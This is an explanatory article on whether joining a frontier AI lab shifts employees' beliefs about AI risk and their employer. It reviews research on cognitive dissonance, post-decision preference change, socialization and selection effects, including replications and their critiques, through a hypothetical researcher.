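# How joining an AI lab may change what people believe: cognitive dissonance, escalation of commitment, socialization and groupthink

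## What does it mean to say that joining an AI lab changes what people believe?

Frontier AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of their employees joined because they thought advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, and hoped to make one less likely from the inside. Critics say that working at a lab then leads these people to think the danger is smaller, their employer more trustworthy or the company's strategy more justified than they would have thought if they had not joined. People who make this claim usually base their explanation on social psychology and organizational research, where researchers have studied since the 1950s how people fit their beliefs to their decisions, jobs and colleagues.

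Some versions of this claim are stronger than others. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives a moderate one. 80,000 Hours thinks some lab jobs are well worth taking, but some of the people it consulted warned that lab staff may change their minds because of the people around them rather than for reasons they would endorse. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely, since the leading companies show at least some concern about the risks. An earlier version of the guide, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, described the danger most precisely, as changing your mind without ever meeting an argument you would accept today. Holly Elmore's *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025) allows no exceptions. Elmore argues that when one worried person joins a company of a thousand, all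 the influence will be the company's on that person. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying beneath the post, reported a different impression and asked how the corruption would show itself. Answering that question requires a more precise claim than Elmore's.

Ruth, an imaginary machine-learning researcher, has spent three years at a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. She puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent and thinks the labs are moving too fast. She turns down a government post to join a lab's safety team. Part of her pay is equity, company shares that vest (become hers) in stages over four years. Two years later she is still there, puts the chance at 10 percent and thinks her employer's strategy is about right.

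The drop from 20 to 10 percent does not show that the job changed Ruth's mind, because everyone learned something about AI in those two years and she would have revised her estimate at the nonprofit too. Suppose it would have fallen to 14 percent there. Then the job accounts for four of the ten points. The claim that joining a lab changes what people believe is only about those four points, the gap between what she believes at the lab and what she would have believed outside it at the same date. Nobody can observe the 14 percent, which is the main reason this subject is difficult.

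Besides the gap, critics mean that Ruth's belief changed in a way she would have rejected on her first day. If the four points came from experiments that she saw at the lab, and that would have persuaded her just as well before she joined, then the job did change her belief, but nobody has much cause to complain. Asking her will not settle which happened; *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, which a researcher wrote just before joining a lab's safety team, warns that the change may come slowly and without one's noticing. A record from before the job is better evidence than memory, and one commenter on Elmore's post suggested that people should publicly name, before they join, the events that would make them leave.

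### Beliefs about the risk and beliefs about the employer

Ruth's 10 percent is a risk belief, and her approval of the strategy is a role belief. People arguing about labs often conflate the two. Risk beliefs are about the technology, such as how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it might come, and how hard it would be to prevent. Role beliefs are about the employer and the employee's place in it, such as whether the world is better off with this lab than without it, whether its leaders will keep their word, and whether the employee's own work helps.

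A person can be pessimistic about AI and still approve of the lab they work for. In November 2025, shortly before he started at Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a double-digit percentage estimate of the chance that the kind of technology Anthropic builds will destroy humanity's future. He also wrote that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. Yet he thought Anthropic was a net good for the world in expectation, and that his own job there could be worth doing even if the company were not a net good.

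The two kinds of belief can reasonably move in opposite directions. The usual defence of a safety-minded lab is that somebody else would build the technology anyway, with less care. If that is true, then the more dangerous the technology is, the more it matters that its builder is careful. Ruth might see unreleased models, raise her estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 30 percent, and conclude that the world needs her employer more than she had thought. Researchers would think she had resisted the lab's influence if they asked her only about catastrophe, and that she had given in to it if they asked only about trust in the company.

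### Four mechanisms

*Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with one's own conduct. Ruth thinks AI may kill a great many people, and she works for a company that builds it. She could end the clash by quitting, but it is easier to revise a belief. She might decide that the risk is lower than she thought, that this lab is the responsible one, or that her project matters a lot. Choosing the job also produces dissonance. Coppin, Delplanque and colleagues (2012), in *When Flexibility Is Stable*, describe post-decision dissonance as a conflict between the bad features of the option a person chose and the good features of the one they rejected. People can ease it by thinking better of what they chose and worse of what they rejected, which in Ruth's case is the government post.

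*Organizational socialization* is the process by which a newcomer learns and takes on an organization's knowledge, norms and values. *Who can afford to dissent at work?* (Ak, Turkmenoglu and colleagues, 2024) describes the stages researchers usually distinguish: expectations before entry, an encounter with the real workplace, and an adaptation after which the newcomer no longer feels like an outsider. A newcomer can learn a norm without believing in it, and her beliefs change only if she comes to accept the norm herself. Ruth, for example, may notice within a month that her colleagues find talk of a pause in AI development naive, and still disagree with them.

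The direction of the change depends on whom Ruth talks to. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* offers a rule of thumb: expect your views to drift towards the median of the people you hear from and the things you read. If Ruth, at 20 percent, joins 999 colleagues at 10 percent and they all settle on the average, they end up at 10.01 percent. Ruth moves by almost ten points and everybody else by a hundredth of a point. Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, makes a similar complaint about spending long hours with people who are paid as you are. A commenter replied that beliefs in an organization converge, so worried staff also pull the lab towards their view. They do, but in this example each one moves the others by only a hundredth of a point. The effect is larger if many worried people join or if they join near the top. Ruth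 will not talk to all 999 colleagues, though. On a team of ten whose other members all say 30 percent, the same averaging would raise her estimate to 29 percent.

*Escalation of commitment* means putting more resources into a chosen course than its prospects justify, after evidence that it is failing. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, list three marks of such a situation: somebody has invested money, time or effort in an initial choice, bad news about it arrives, and it is possible to continue or withdraw. This describes Ruth's superiors better than it describes Ruth. She did not choose the lab's strategy, and Lee, Keil and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment*, found that people who inherit a failing goal persist with it less than people who set it themselves.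 But Ruth did choose her job, and the two years of effort she has put into it are a sunk cost, which no later decision can recover.

*Groupthink* is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for the failure of a cohesive group to examine alternatives because its members seek agreement. *Cognitive biases as interrupters in evidence based practice decision-making* lists its signs: members censor themselves and dissenters, stereotype outsiders, and keep up an appearance of unanimity. Unlike the other mechanisms, groupthink is a fault in a group's decisions. Ruth's team could approve a model release without discussion even if every member had private doubts about it. *Making better decisions in groups* says that groups lose independent judgement either because members adapt to one another or because they were too alike to begin with. In the second case, the lab may not have changed anyone's beliefs.

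### Four rival explanations

*Selection* is a difference between staff and outsiders that comes from who applies, is hired and stays. 80,000 Hours says that lab employees are mostly honest about the good their company does, but warns that they ended up there partly because they believe in its decisions. Some of this sorting is deliberate. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic gives all candidates a culture interview that includes a question about putting the mission above the future share price. Sorting also continues after hiring. If staff who lose faith in the company resign, average trust among those who remain rises even though none of them has changed their mind.

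Unlike the other rival explanations, *financial interest* is compatible with almost everything the critics claim. On this account, Ruth's belief did change for a bad reason, but the reason was her shares rather than her colleagues or her need for consistency. Financial interest may work through motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence so as to reach the conclusion they want, usually without noticing. It may also leave her beliefs unchanged and affect only what she is willing to do about them.

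Under *learning from inside information*, the job changed Ruth's belief, but nothing went wrong. She sees unreleased models, safety results and how decisions are made, and hears good arguments from people who know more than she does. Carlsmith declined to promise in advance that his views would not move towards his colleagues', because he saw no strong enough reason to mistrust his future conclusions. This explanation is hard to confirm from Ruth's own account, because she would describe her change of mind as learning whether or not it was.

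With *silence*, Ruth changes what she says but not what she believes. A contract may restrict what she says, or she may think a protest group is doing good work but find it awkward to say so in front of her manager. Outsiders who judge by her public remarks will think she has changed her mind.

### What each explanation predicts

The table applies the definitions to Ruth. Its last column is inference from those definitions and not a set of measured results.

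| Explanation | What moves | Direction | When | Does it reverse if she leaves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | Role beliefs first; risk beliefs if those are not enough | In favour of what she chose and did | Around accepting the offer, and after each act she had doubts about | Partly; she then has a decision to leave that needs justifying |
| Socialization | Both kinds | Towards her close colleagues, whether calmer or more worried | Mostly the first weeks and months | Slowly, as new colleagues replace the old |
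| Escalation | Belief that the strategy, or her job, will work out | More favourable than the bad news warrants | Only after a setback | Largely; leaving is the withdrawal she had put off |
| Groupthink | The group's shared judgement; private doubts may survive | Towards the apparent consensus | When a close-knit team has to decide | Quickly, once she hears open disagreement |
| Selection | Nobody's belief | Staff differ from outsiders from the first day | Before entry, and again as doubters resign | No |
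| Financial interest | Any belief that bears on the share price | In favour of the company's commercial success | As her holdings grow in value | When she sells, not when she leaves |
| Learning | Whatever the evidence bears on | Either way | As she gains access | No; she still knows what she saw |
| Silence | Only what she says | Public remarks milder than private views | From her first day | Yes, unless an agreement or unsold shares still bind her |

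Evidence supports some entries in the "when" column. *Pathways through organizational socialization* cites the standard view that socialization is most intense in the weeks and months after someone joins. The evidence on dissonance is mixed. Coppin and colleagues review some studies in which the effect of a choice was gone after 90 minutes and others in which it lasted more than a week. They also review one in which graduates thought less of their chosen employer over the first year.

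What Ruth says should change as soon as she leaves the lab if she had only been keeping quiet, but not if she had learned something. Departures are an imperfect test of this, because people do not leave at random. Those who resign have often lost faith already, so a critical former employee may be someone whom the lab never changed, or someone who changed back before leaving. More than one explanation can also be true at once. Ruth could have been unusually trusting when she was hired, have learned something real, and own shares that make her glad to believe it.

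### How researchers measure such effects

Researchers report how large a difference is as an effect size. The usual one, *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. Suppose lab staff rate the danger of AI at 40 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, similar outsiders rate it at 50, and the standard deviation within each group is 20. Then *d* = (50 − 40) / 20 = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Even at 0.5, the groups overlap a great deal. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random outsider rates the danger higher than a random staff member about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ. The effect size doesn't show what caused the difference, because selection could produce the same 0.5 as socialization.

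A meta-analysis combines many studies of one question into an average that gives larger studies more weight. If a study of 50 people finds 0.6 and a study of 450 finds 0.1, the average weighted by number of people is 0.15, rather than the simple average of 0.35. Publication bias can make this average misleading by distorting which studies are available to include. Journals have long preferred positive results, so studies that find nothing tend to go unpublished. In an experiment with 20 people in each of two groups, a difference has to reach about 0.64 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If the true effect is 0.2 and journals publish only significant results, every published study of that size that finds the effect will overstate it at least threefold, and averaging those studies will not correct the error.

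Registered replications are the main remedy. Researchers repeat an earlier study after publicly fixing the sample size and the analysis. In the strictest form, a journal agrees to publish the study before anyone has seen the data. Dhanda and colleagues, for example, repeated a 1976 experiment that had found effects of 0.49 and 0.55. They calculated that 219 participants would give them a 95 percent chance of detecting effects of that size, and they recruited 403.

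Nobody assigns researchers to AI labs at random, as psychologists can assign students to experimental conditions. The nearest substitute is a natural experiment, in which an unplanned event sorts similar people into different situations. Suppose Ruth's lab had made offers to forty comparable researchers, and a sudden hiring freeze on a Friday cancelled every offer still unsigned. Those who signed on Thursday and those who meant to sign on Monday would differ in little except the job, though the keenest may have signed first. Comparing the two groups' views two years later would give a fair estimate of how much joining changes beliefs, which nobody can observe for Ruth alone.

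## Do people change their beliefs to fit what they have said and done?

Since the 1950s, psychologists have randomly assigned people to argue for something they do not believe, mostly to test cognitive dissonance. They published the largest such test yet in 2024. Ruth would be in a similar position if her manager asked her to write a public post defending the release of a model that she thinks the lab should have tested for longer.

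### Festinger's theory

The American social psychologist Leon Festinger published the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. *Cognitive Dissonance*, an online teaching text by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, explains how the theory works. A cognition is a piece of knowledge or opinion about the world, oneself or one's own behaviour. Two cognitions are inconsistent if they bear on the same matter and the opposite of one follows from the other. The discomfort of holding both motivates people to reduce the inconsistency. Ruth's two cognitions would be "the release was hasty" and "I told the public it was careful".

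Once the post is out she can hardly take it back, but she could decide that the release was careful after all. This is attitude change, the response researchers have mostly studied. She could also add a justification, for example that writing the post earns her a say in the next release. She could trivialize the matter (nobody reads company posts) or deny responsibility for it (her manager told her to write it). She might also blame her discomfort on a bad night's sleep, and then she would have no reason to change anything.

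Most of these responses do not change Ruth's opinion of the release. But the added justification is a new belief about her own usefulness at the lab, which is one of the role beliefs that critics worry about. Someone who asked her only about the model would miss it. The theory is also hard to test because there are so many possible responses. If Ruth's opinion of the release does not change, a defender of the theory can always suppose that she reduced the dissonance in a way nobody measured.

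### One dollar or twenty

In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on deliberately dull tasks, such as filling a tray with spools and turning pegs. The experimenter then offered some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been interesting. A comparison group did the tasks but wasn't asked to lie. Afterwards all the students, 20 in each group, rated how enjoyable the tasks had been on a scale from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 in the comparison group, −0.05 among students paid $20, and +1.35 among those paid $1.

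Psychologists of the time generally expected larger rewards to produce larger changes. Festinger explained the opposite result by arguing that $20, more than $200 in today's money, was a good enough reason to tell a small lie, so a student who took it could go on thinking the tasks were dull. A dollar was a poor reason, so for students paid $1 the inconsistency remained, and the easiest way to remove it was to decide that the tasks had not been so bad. Oddly, this implies that the more an AI lab pays Ruth to defend it, the less she needs to believe what she says.

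Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of money. In the usual experiment, called induced compliance, students write an essay for a position they oppose. The experimenter reminds some students that they are free to refuse and simply tells the others to write. Being told to write gives students an excuse, as being paid $20 did, so those who felt free to refuse should change their attitudes more. Researchers reported this result, and many concluded that free choice was necessary for attitude change.

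In the 1960s, Daryl Bem proposed a rival account, self-perception, in which people often work out their own attitudes as an observer would, by looking at their behavior. An observer who hears someone praise a task for $1 will probably think the praise is sincere, but will discount it if the speaker was paid $20. On Bem's account, the students applied the same reasoning to themselves, without feeling discomfort or needing to be consistent. Since the two theories predict the same ratings, psychologists spent years arguing over whether the discomfort is real and whether it changes anyone's mind.

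### The 2024 replication

Most of the experiments in that argument were very small. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) collected 104 essay experiments from more than fifty years of research. The median study had 13.5 people per condition, and none was registered in advance. With groups that small, a difference has to reach about *d* = 0.8 to be statistically significant. A 2011 meta-analysis put the average effect of induced compliance at 0.81. The match may be a coincidence, but publication bias would also produce it. A 2014 meta-analysis found a smaller average effect of 0.51.

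*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports a registered test with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Vaidis and colleagues modelled it on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, in which 30 students wrote essays about banning alcohol on campus. That experiment had found a very large effect, of 2.40. Vaidis and colleagues chose it because it had measured attitudes before and after the essay and had used two comparison groups.

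At least a week before the session, students at most of the laboratories rated a proposal to raise tuition fees, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). At the session they all read that a university committee was considering a substantial increase. What happened next depended on the condition:

- In the low-choice condition, the student read that the committee already had enough arguments against the increase and now wanted arguments in favour. The experimenter then told the student to begin.
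- In the high-choice condition, the student read the same request for arguments in favour, but the experimenter said that taking part was voluntary, asked whether the student was willing, and handed over a consent form to sign.
- In the neutral condition, the student read a request to suggest other topics that future committees should look into, and got the same reminder and form as in the high-choice condition.

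Everyone had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs, and then rated the fee increase again. The experimenters did not know which of the students with a free choice were writing about fees and which were writing about something else, so their expectations could not easily influence the comparison between those two groups.

| Average rating | High choice, for the fee increase | Low choice, for the fee increase | High choice, neutral topic |
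|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the increase before (1 to 9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support for the increase after (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change, among students measured twice | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer (*d* = 0.77), but it had no detectable effect on their attitudes. The difference in final attitude between the high-choice and low-choice groups was −0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. Free choice adds very little, if anything, in this procedure. Arguing for the fee increase did affect attitudes. Students who did so by choice ended up more favourable to it than the neutral writers, by 0.26 on the final rating and 0.31 on the change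 from the first rating to the second.

These effects are small. On a nine-point scale, the students who argued for the increase moved by about one point, but the neutral writers moved by half a point without arguing for it. The arguing itself therefore accounts for about half a point. Part of the neutral writers' shift may come from the scale, since someone who starts at 1.6 has almost no room to move down. The average essay writer still firmly opposed higher fees.

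Vaidis and colleagues found the same pattern with a four-question measure of attitude, and found no significant differences in effect size between laboratories. The pattern also held when they excluded students who had refused to write or had not followed the instructions. Earlier researchers had usually excluded such students from their main results, sometimes a fifth of the students in a condition. Excluding these students can create an apparent effect where there is none, because those who refuse tend to have the strongest opinions and would have been the least likely to change them.

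### Why arguing mattered and choice did not

Self-persuasion, which requires neither discomfort nor free choice, fits the attitude ratings well. A student who spends five minutes looking for reasons to raise fees will probably find a few decent ones, whether she volunteered or was told to do it. In earlier experiments, people who came up with arguments at a researcher's request sometimes came to agree with them, particularly when the arguments were easy to think of.

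Bem's self-perception theory fits less well. An observer would not infer much about a student's opinions from an essay she wrote on instruction, so this theory also predicts that choice should matter. Vaidis and colleagues object that students who argued for the fee increase felt more uncomfortable (*d* = 0.22) and more conflicted (*d* = 0.58) than students who wrote neutral essays, and the theory involves neither feeling.

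Festinger's theory does involve such feelings, and his original version was about inconsistency, not choice. Some theorists have recently gone back to that version and can count the replication as partial support. Willem Sleegers, one of the replication's two lead authors, also said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that the effect of the essay "tends to support the core hypothesis".

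But among the students who had freely argued for the increase, the more uncomfortable or conflicted a student felt, the less favourable she was to higher fees afterwards. If conflict had caused the shift, adjusting for it should have narrowed the gap between these students and the neutral writers, but the gap grew from 0.46 to 0.63 points. This does not rule out dissonance. Students reported their feelings after rating the fee increase, so those who had changed their minds may already have felt better. Students who hated the idea of higher fees may also have disliked writing the essay and been harder to persuade.

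The theory has lost its best-known evidence. The effect of choice was the main reason to think these experiments showed dissonance, because people can persuade themselves by writing an essay whether or not they chose to write it. Without that effect, it is hard to tell from an essay experiment whether dissonance or self-persuasion changed people's attitudes. The replication tested only induced compliance, so it doesn't show whether dissonance changes attitudes in other situations, such as after people choose between two attractive options or go through a severe initiation.

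### The critics and the reply

Several psychologists think the replication was not a fair test of choice. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that students in the low-choice condition rated their freedom at 4.44, close to the middle of the scale. If these students felt fairly free, they should also have experienced dissonance, which would explain why both groups changed their attitudes. In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the data using each student's reported sense of freedom instead of the experimenter's instructions. Among students who had argued for the fee increase, only those who felt free moved towards it. Pauer and colleagues also suggested that the low-choice instruction may no longer work as it once did, because consent forms now stress that research is voluntary and people are used to being offered choices, such as whether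 to accept a website's cookies.

Sleegers and colleagues replied that participants in the low-choice conditions of nine earlier studies had reported feeling even freer, and that the researchers had still interpreted those results as support for dissonance theory. They also noted that the reanalysis shows a correlation. Students who strongly opposed higher fees might have felt less free and also been harder to persuade, without either causing the other. In the neutral condition, students who felt freer moved less towards the fee increase, which dissonance theory does not obviously explain.

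The reply is more convincing about the reanalysis than about the low-choice condition. Nobody knows how much freedom a person has to feel before dissonance sets in. If there is a threshold and both groups were above it, the replication could not have found an effect of choice. But if dissonance grows steadily with felt freedom, a two-point difference between groups of more than 1,300 people should have produced some effect. Sleegers and colleagues acknowledge that norms in laboratories have changed since the 1980s and that this might explain the result, but they do not think critics should be able to defend the theory by adding conditions that nobody specified beforehand. One suggestion was that the short task before the essay had made the issue seem less important. They answered that people are almost always doing something else beforehand, so an effect this fragile would hardly ever occur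 in ordinary life, which would include life in an office.

The Harmon-Joneses returned to the argument in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), noting that the 1983 article reported two experiments and only one found the predicted change in attitude, which makes it a strange one to replicate. This is a fair criticism of the choice, but it also suggests that the classic effect was never very reliable. They also cited research in which the attitudes expressed by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, moved towards an essay it had just written, and moved further if the prompt offered a choice. They argued that the model must have learned this from people. It may have, but it could also have learned it from descriptions of dissonance experiments, which are in most psychology textbooks.

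### Conscripts and cadets

Experiments in which people write for five minutes are a poor guide to the effects of years in a job. Some countries have chosen conscripts by lottery, which gives researchers a natural experiment on a much larger scale. The men who have to serve differ from those who don't only by chance, and they often spend six months to a year in an institution with strong values.

Jakobsen and Serritzlew (2026), in *Does universal conscription impose a civic penalty?*, surveyed Danish men 15 years after they had entered the draft lottery. The men it selected were no different from the rest in national attachment, trust or willingness to contribute to society, but they were more interested in politics and slightly less authoritarian on one measure. The selected group included men who never served, which avoids selection bias but dilutes any effect of service itself.

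In Argentina the effects were larger. Ronconi and Ramos-Toro (2023), in *Nation-Building Through Military Service*, found that former conscripts still had a stronger national identity decades later, though they were no more likely to vote or pay taxes. They attribute this partly to the values the army taught. Jakobsen and Serritzlew also review Argentine research that found a more military outlook and more sexist attitudes among former conscripts. Long immersion in an institution can therefore change people's values for decades, though it does not always.

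The implications of these studies for dissonance are less clear. Conscripts can explain their service by the fact that the law required it, so the classic theory predicts little change in their attitudes. If acting against one's views is enough by itself to change them, reluctant soldiers should come to approve of the army, but the Danish study did not examine reluctant soldiers separately. Teaching or discipline could have changed the Argentine conscripts.

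During the Vietnam War, the American draft lottery apparently led some men to change their opinions to fit their interests, rather than anything they had said or done. According to The New Republic's *The Lottery That Made Some Boomer Men Liberal*, the political scientists Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker found that college-bound men with low numbers, who were first in line for the draft, had more negative views of the war in 1973 and became more liberal. Military service did not explain this, and the prospect of being sent to Vietnam was apparently enough to change their views.

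The same lottery allowed a closer test of dissonance. Many students had joined the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which trains army officers at American universities, partly to avoid the draft. Students who then drew a safe number had lost a main reason for joining. Barry Staw, in *The Attitudinal and Behavioral Consequences of Changing a Major Organizational Reward*, compared cadets who could still leave with cadets who had signed a binding contract. Cadets with safe numbers tended to leave if they could. Among those bound by contract, cadets with safe numbers liked ROTC more, and got better grades in it, than cadets who would otherwise have faced the draft.

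Festinger would have predicted this. The bound cadets with safe numbers had no outside justification left for their membership, so they found one in ROTC itself. This is only one study, from the 1970s, but the cadets were members of a real organization, and those who lost their justification lost it by chance. Ruth would be in a comparable position if she had joined her lab because of a safety commitment that it later dropped. But she can resign, so she is closer to the cadets who left. The prediction about bound cadets would apply to her only to the extent that she felt unable to leave.

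### "When Prophecy Fails"

Cognitive dissonance first became known through a book about a small religious group. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a flood would destroy much of North America on December 21 and that aliens would rescue her followers beforehand. Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under false pretences, along with paid observers. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reports that when neither the aliens nor the flood came, the believers kept their beliefs and began to seek converts, which they had hardly done before. Martin had explained the failure with a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light.

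Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan were unsealed in early 2025, according to the history site Bunk. Kelly (2025) used them in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. Martin and her closest followers had sought converts for months before December. They sent letters to editors, published magazine articles and planned a book, and Martin believed aliens had ordered her to spread the news. After the prophecy failed, the group soon dissolved and Martin recanted.

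The researchers also interfered with what they were studying. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and treated him as a spiritual authority. On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken told Charles Laughead, one of her main followers, that he was losing his faith, and asked for help. Laughead said in a long reply, "I can't afford to doubt", which Riecken took as confirmation of the theory. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Kelly also lists later studies of groups whose prophecies failed, including Jehovah's Witnesses and a Baha'i group. In these groups, failure generally reduced conviction or efforts to win converts.

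The historian Aaron Gulyas, quoted in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, doubts that flaws in this one study undermine cognitive dissonance as a concept. He also said that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO beliefs in general. The Harmon-Joneses add that Festinger never predicted that believers would always become more convinced, or that the effect would last. They cite a 1975 experiment in which Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God later reported stronger belief in his divinity. That experiment has to be judged separately, but the Chicago group is no longer a good example of people believing something more firmly because events have refuted it.

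### Writing in the employer's name

The best evidence suggests that writing the post defending the release will make Ruth think slightly better of it. An effect as large as the one on the students' final ratings (0.26) would be about five points in the earlier example, where lab staff rated the danger of AI from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20. Nobody has measured this in people who speak for AI labs. Vaidis and colleagues asked for the students' attitudes immediately after the essay, so they did not test whether the shift lasts a week or builds up in someone who defends her employer every month. Ruth also knows far more about AI than most students know about university budgets, which might make her views harder to change or make her better at thinking of arguments for the release.

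Under the classic theory, her beliefs should shift less if she was acting on orders, because her manager's instruction would explain why she wrote the post. But in the replication, students who were told to write shifted as much as those who had agreed to, which gives no reason to rely on this. The direction of the shift depends on what she argues. A safety researcher who spends her days writing about how a model might escape human control could become more worried, for the same reason that a colleague who writes press releases could become less worried.

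It also matters which explanation is right. If Ruth comes to approve of the release because she cannot bear to have defended something she thought was hasty, her belief has changed for a reason she would have rejected on her first day. If she has instead persuaded herself, she may have found good arguments she had not thought of before, but she looked for them on only one side. In that case, she could correct much of the bias by spending as long on arguments against the release, even if the lab never published them.

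## Does accepting a job make people think better of it and less of its dangers?

Turning down the government post might have changed Ruth's opinions before she wrote anything for the lab. The decision was hard because the lab offered better pay and access to unreleased models, but in government she could have criticised the whole industry in public. If post-decision dissonance works as described earlier, she should have come to think better of the lab and worse of the government post after choosing. The more equally attractive the two jobs had seemed to her, the larger the change should be.

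### Brehm's household goods

In 1956, Brehm's *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* tested both predictions with 225 women studying psychology at the University of Minnesota. Each woman rated eight articles worth $15 to $30, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. She was then offered two of the articles and chose one to keep as payment. Brehm selected the two, though the students thought they were chosen by chance. Some students chose between articles they had rated almost equally, and others between articles they had rated two or three points apart. Brehm boxed each student's choice, put it with her belongings, and later had her rate all eight articles again.

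Students with a close choice raised their rating of the article they took by 0.26 points and lowered their rating of the other by 0.66, so the gap between the two widened by 0.92. After an easier choice, it widened by 0.62. Among students who read a short report on the good and bad points of both articles before the second rating, the gap widened by 0.79 after a close choice and by 0.11 after an easy one. The difference between close and easy choices was statistically significant only in this group. Students who received an article as a gift did not rate it higher afterwards, so ownership alone does not explain the result.

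Psychologists call this widening gap the spreading of alternatives and have commonly taken it as a sign that people were reducing dissonance (Lee and Holyoak, 2023). But Brehm had left out 48 students because they chose the article they had rated lower. He checked whether excluding them could explain the result and concluded that it could not. Their choices were nevertheless a sign of a flaw in his method, and later experimenters copied that method for fifty years.

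### Spreading without any change of mind

Brehm's method can show people rating a job higher after choosing it, and the rejected job lower, even when nobody has changed her mind. Suppose 100 graduates each have two offers, one from a lab and one from a ministry, and each rates both at 7 out of 10. These ratings are imprecise, and 50 of the graduates actually value the lab at 8 and the ministry at 6, while the other 50 value them the other way round. Each takes the job she values more. When they rate the jobs again they make new errors, but these cancel out across 100 people, so the average is 8 for the job they took and 6 for the one they turned down. A researcher using Brehm's method would report that the chosen job gained a point and the rejected job lost one. This two-point spread appears because the researcher sorted the ratings by a choice that revealed what each graduate already preferred.

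A comparison group that rates the jobs twice without choosing does not help. If another 100 graduates have the same preferences, both jobs will average 7 both times, because there are no choices to sort the ratings by, and it will look as though choosing caused the first group's spread. Researchers can fix this by having the second group choose after their second rating and sorting their ratings by that choice. In this example, the ratings would show the same two-point spread, even though the graduates made them before choosing.

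Chen and Risen made and tested this argument in their 2010 paper, *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*. They had 80 people rank fifteen art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made their choice before the second ranking, and their chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. The other half chose after the second ranking, but the prints they would choose and reject had already moved apart by an average of 1.75 places. The difference between the groups was well within what chance could produce.

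The same error can occur without any ratings. In a 2007 experiment, four-year-olds chose between two of three stickers they seemed to like equally, and then between the sticker they had rejected and the third. They took the rejected one only 37 percent of the time. The researchers compared this with 50 percent and inferred that rejecting a sticker had made the children like it less. But if a child slightly prefers some stickers to others, her first choice of A over B leaves three possible orders: ABC, ACB and CAB. C comes before B in two of them, so even if her preferences don't change, she should take B only about a third of the time. Selinger and Tapp, in *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm*, compare the researchers' error to the mistake people make in the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle in which the host gives away information by opening a door.

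Chen and Risen also tried to prove that spreading must appear whenever ratings are imperfect and people's choices partly reflect stable preferences. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* shows that their theorem is incorrect as stated, though a version holds in a particular case. This weakens the claim that the flaw affects every such experiment, but Chen and Risen did observe it in their own.

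### What better experiments find

In a second experiment, Chen and Risen made the choice matter more by promising 100 people the print they picked. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places among those who chose before the second ranking and by 0.94 among those who chose after it, so about half of the spread came from the flaw. The remaining difference of one place out of fifteen might be a real effect of choosing (about *d* = 0.38), but it narrowly missed statistical significance.

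The average effect in later studies was close to that figure. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that had corrected the flaw, with a total of 2,191 participants, and found an effect of 0.40 (95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). It found no evidence of publication bias, but the studies averaged only about 51 people each, and statistical checks do not always detect missing results.

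One way to avoid the flaw is to have people choose blindly, so that their preferences can't guide the choice. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, participants rated holiday destinations and then chose blindly, and their ratings still changed afterwards. But *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large, preregistered online experiment with real incentives that found no support for the idea that choosing changes preferences about gambles. Gambles may leave less room for reinterpretation than paintings or holidays. A job leaves a lot of room, so Ruth can decide that long hours are exciting, or that a government salary was a sign of how little influence she would have had.

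The effect may last for years. Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012), in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, asked students to choose between holiday destinations they had rated equally. The students rated the chosen destinations higher a few minutes later, and still did about three years later. In a comparison group, a computer made the choices, and they had no effect on the ratings. But only nine people in each group gave the later ratings, and the holidays were imaginary, so no one had a bad trip that might have lowered their rating.

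### Graduates choosing employers

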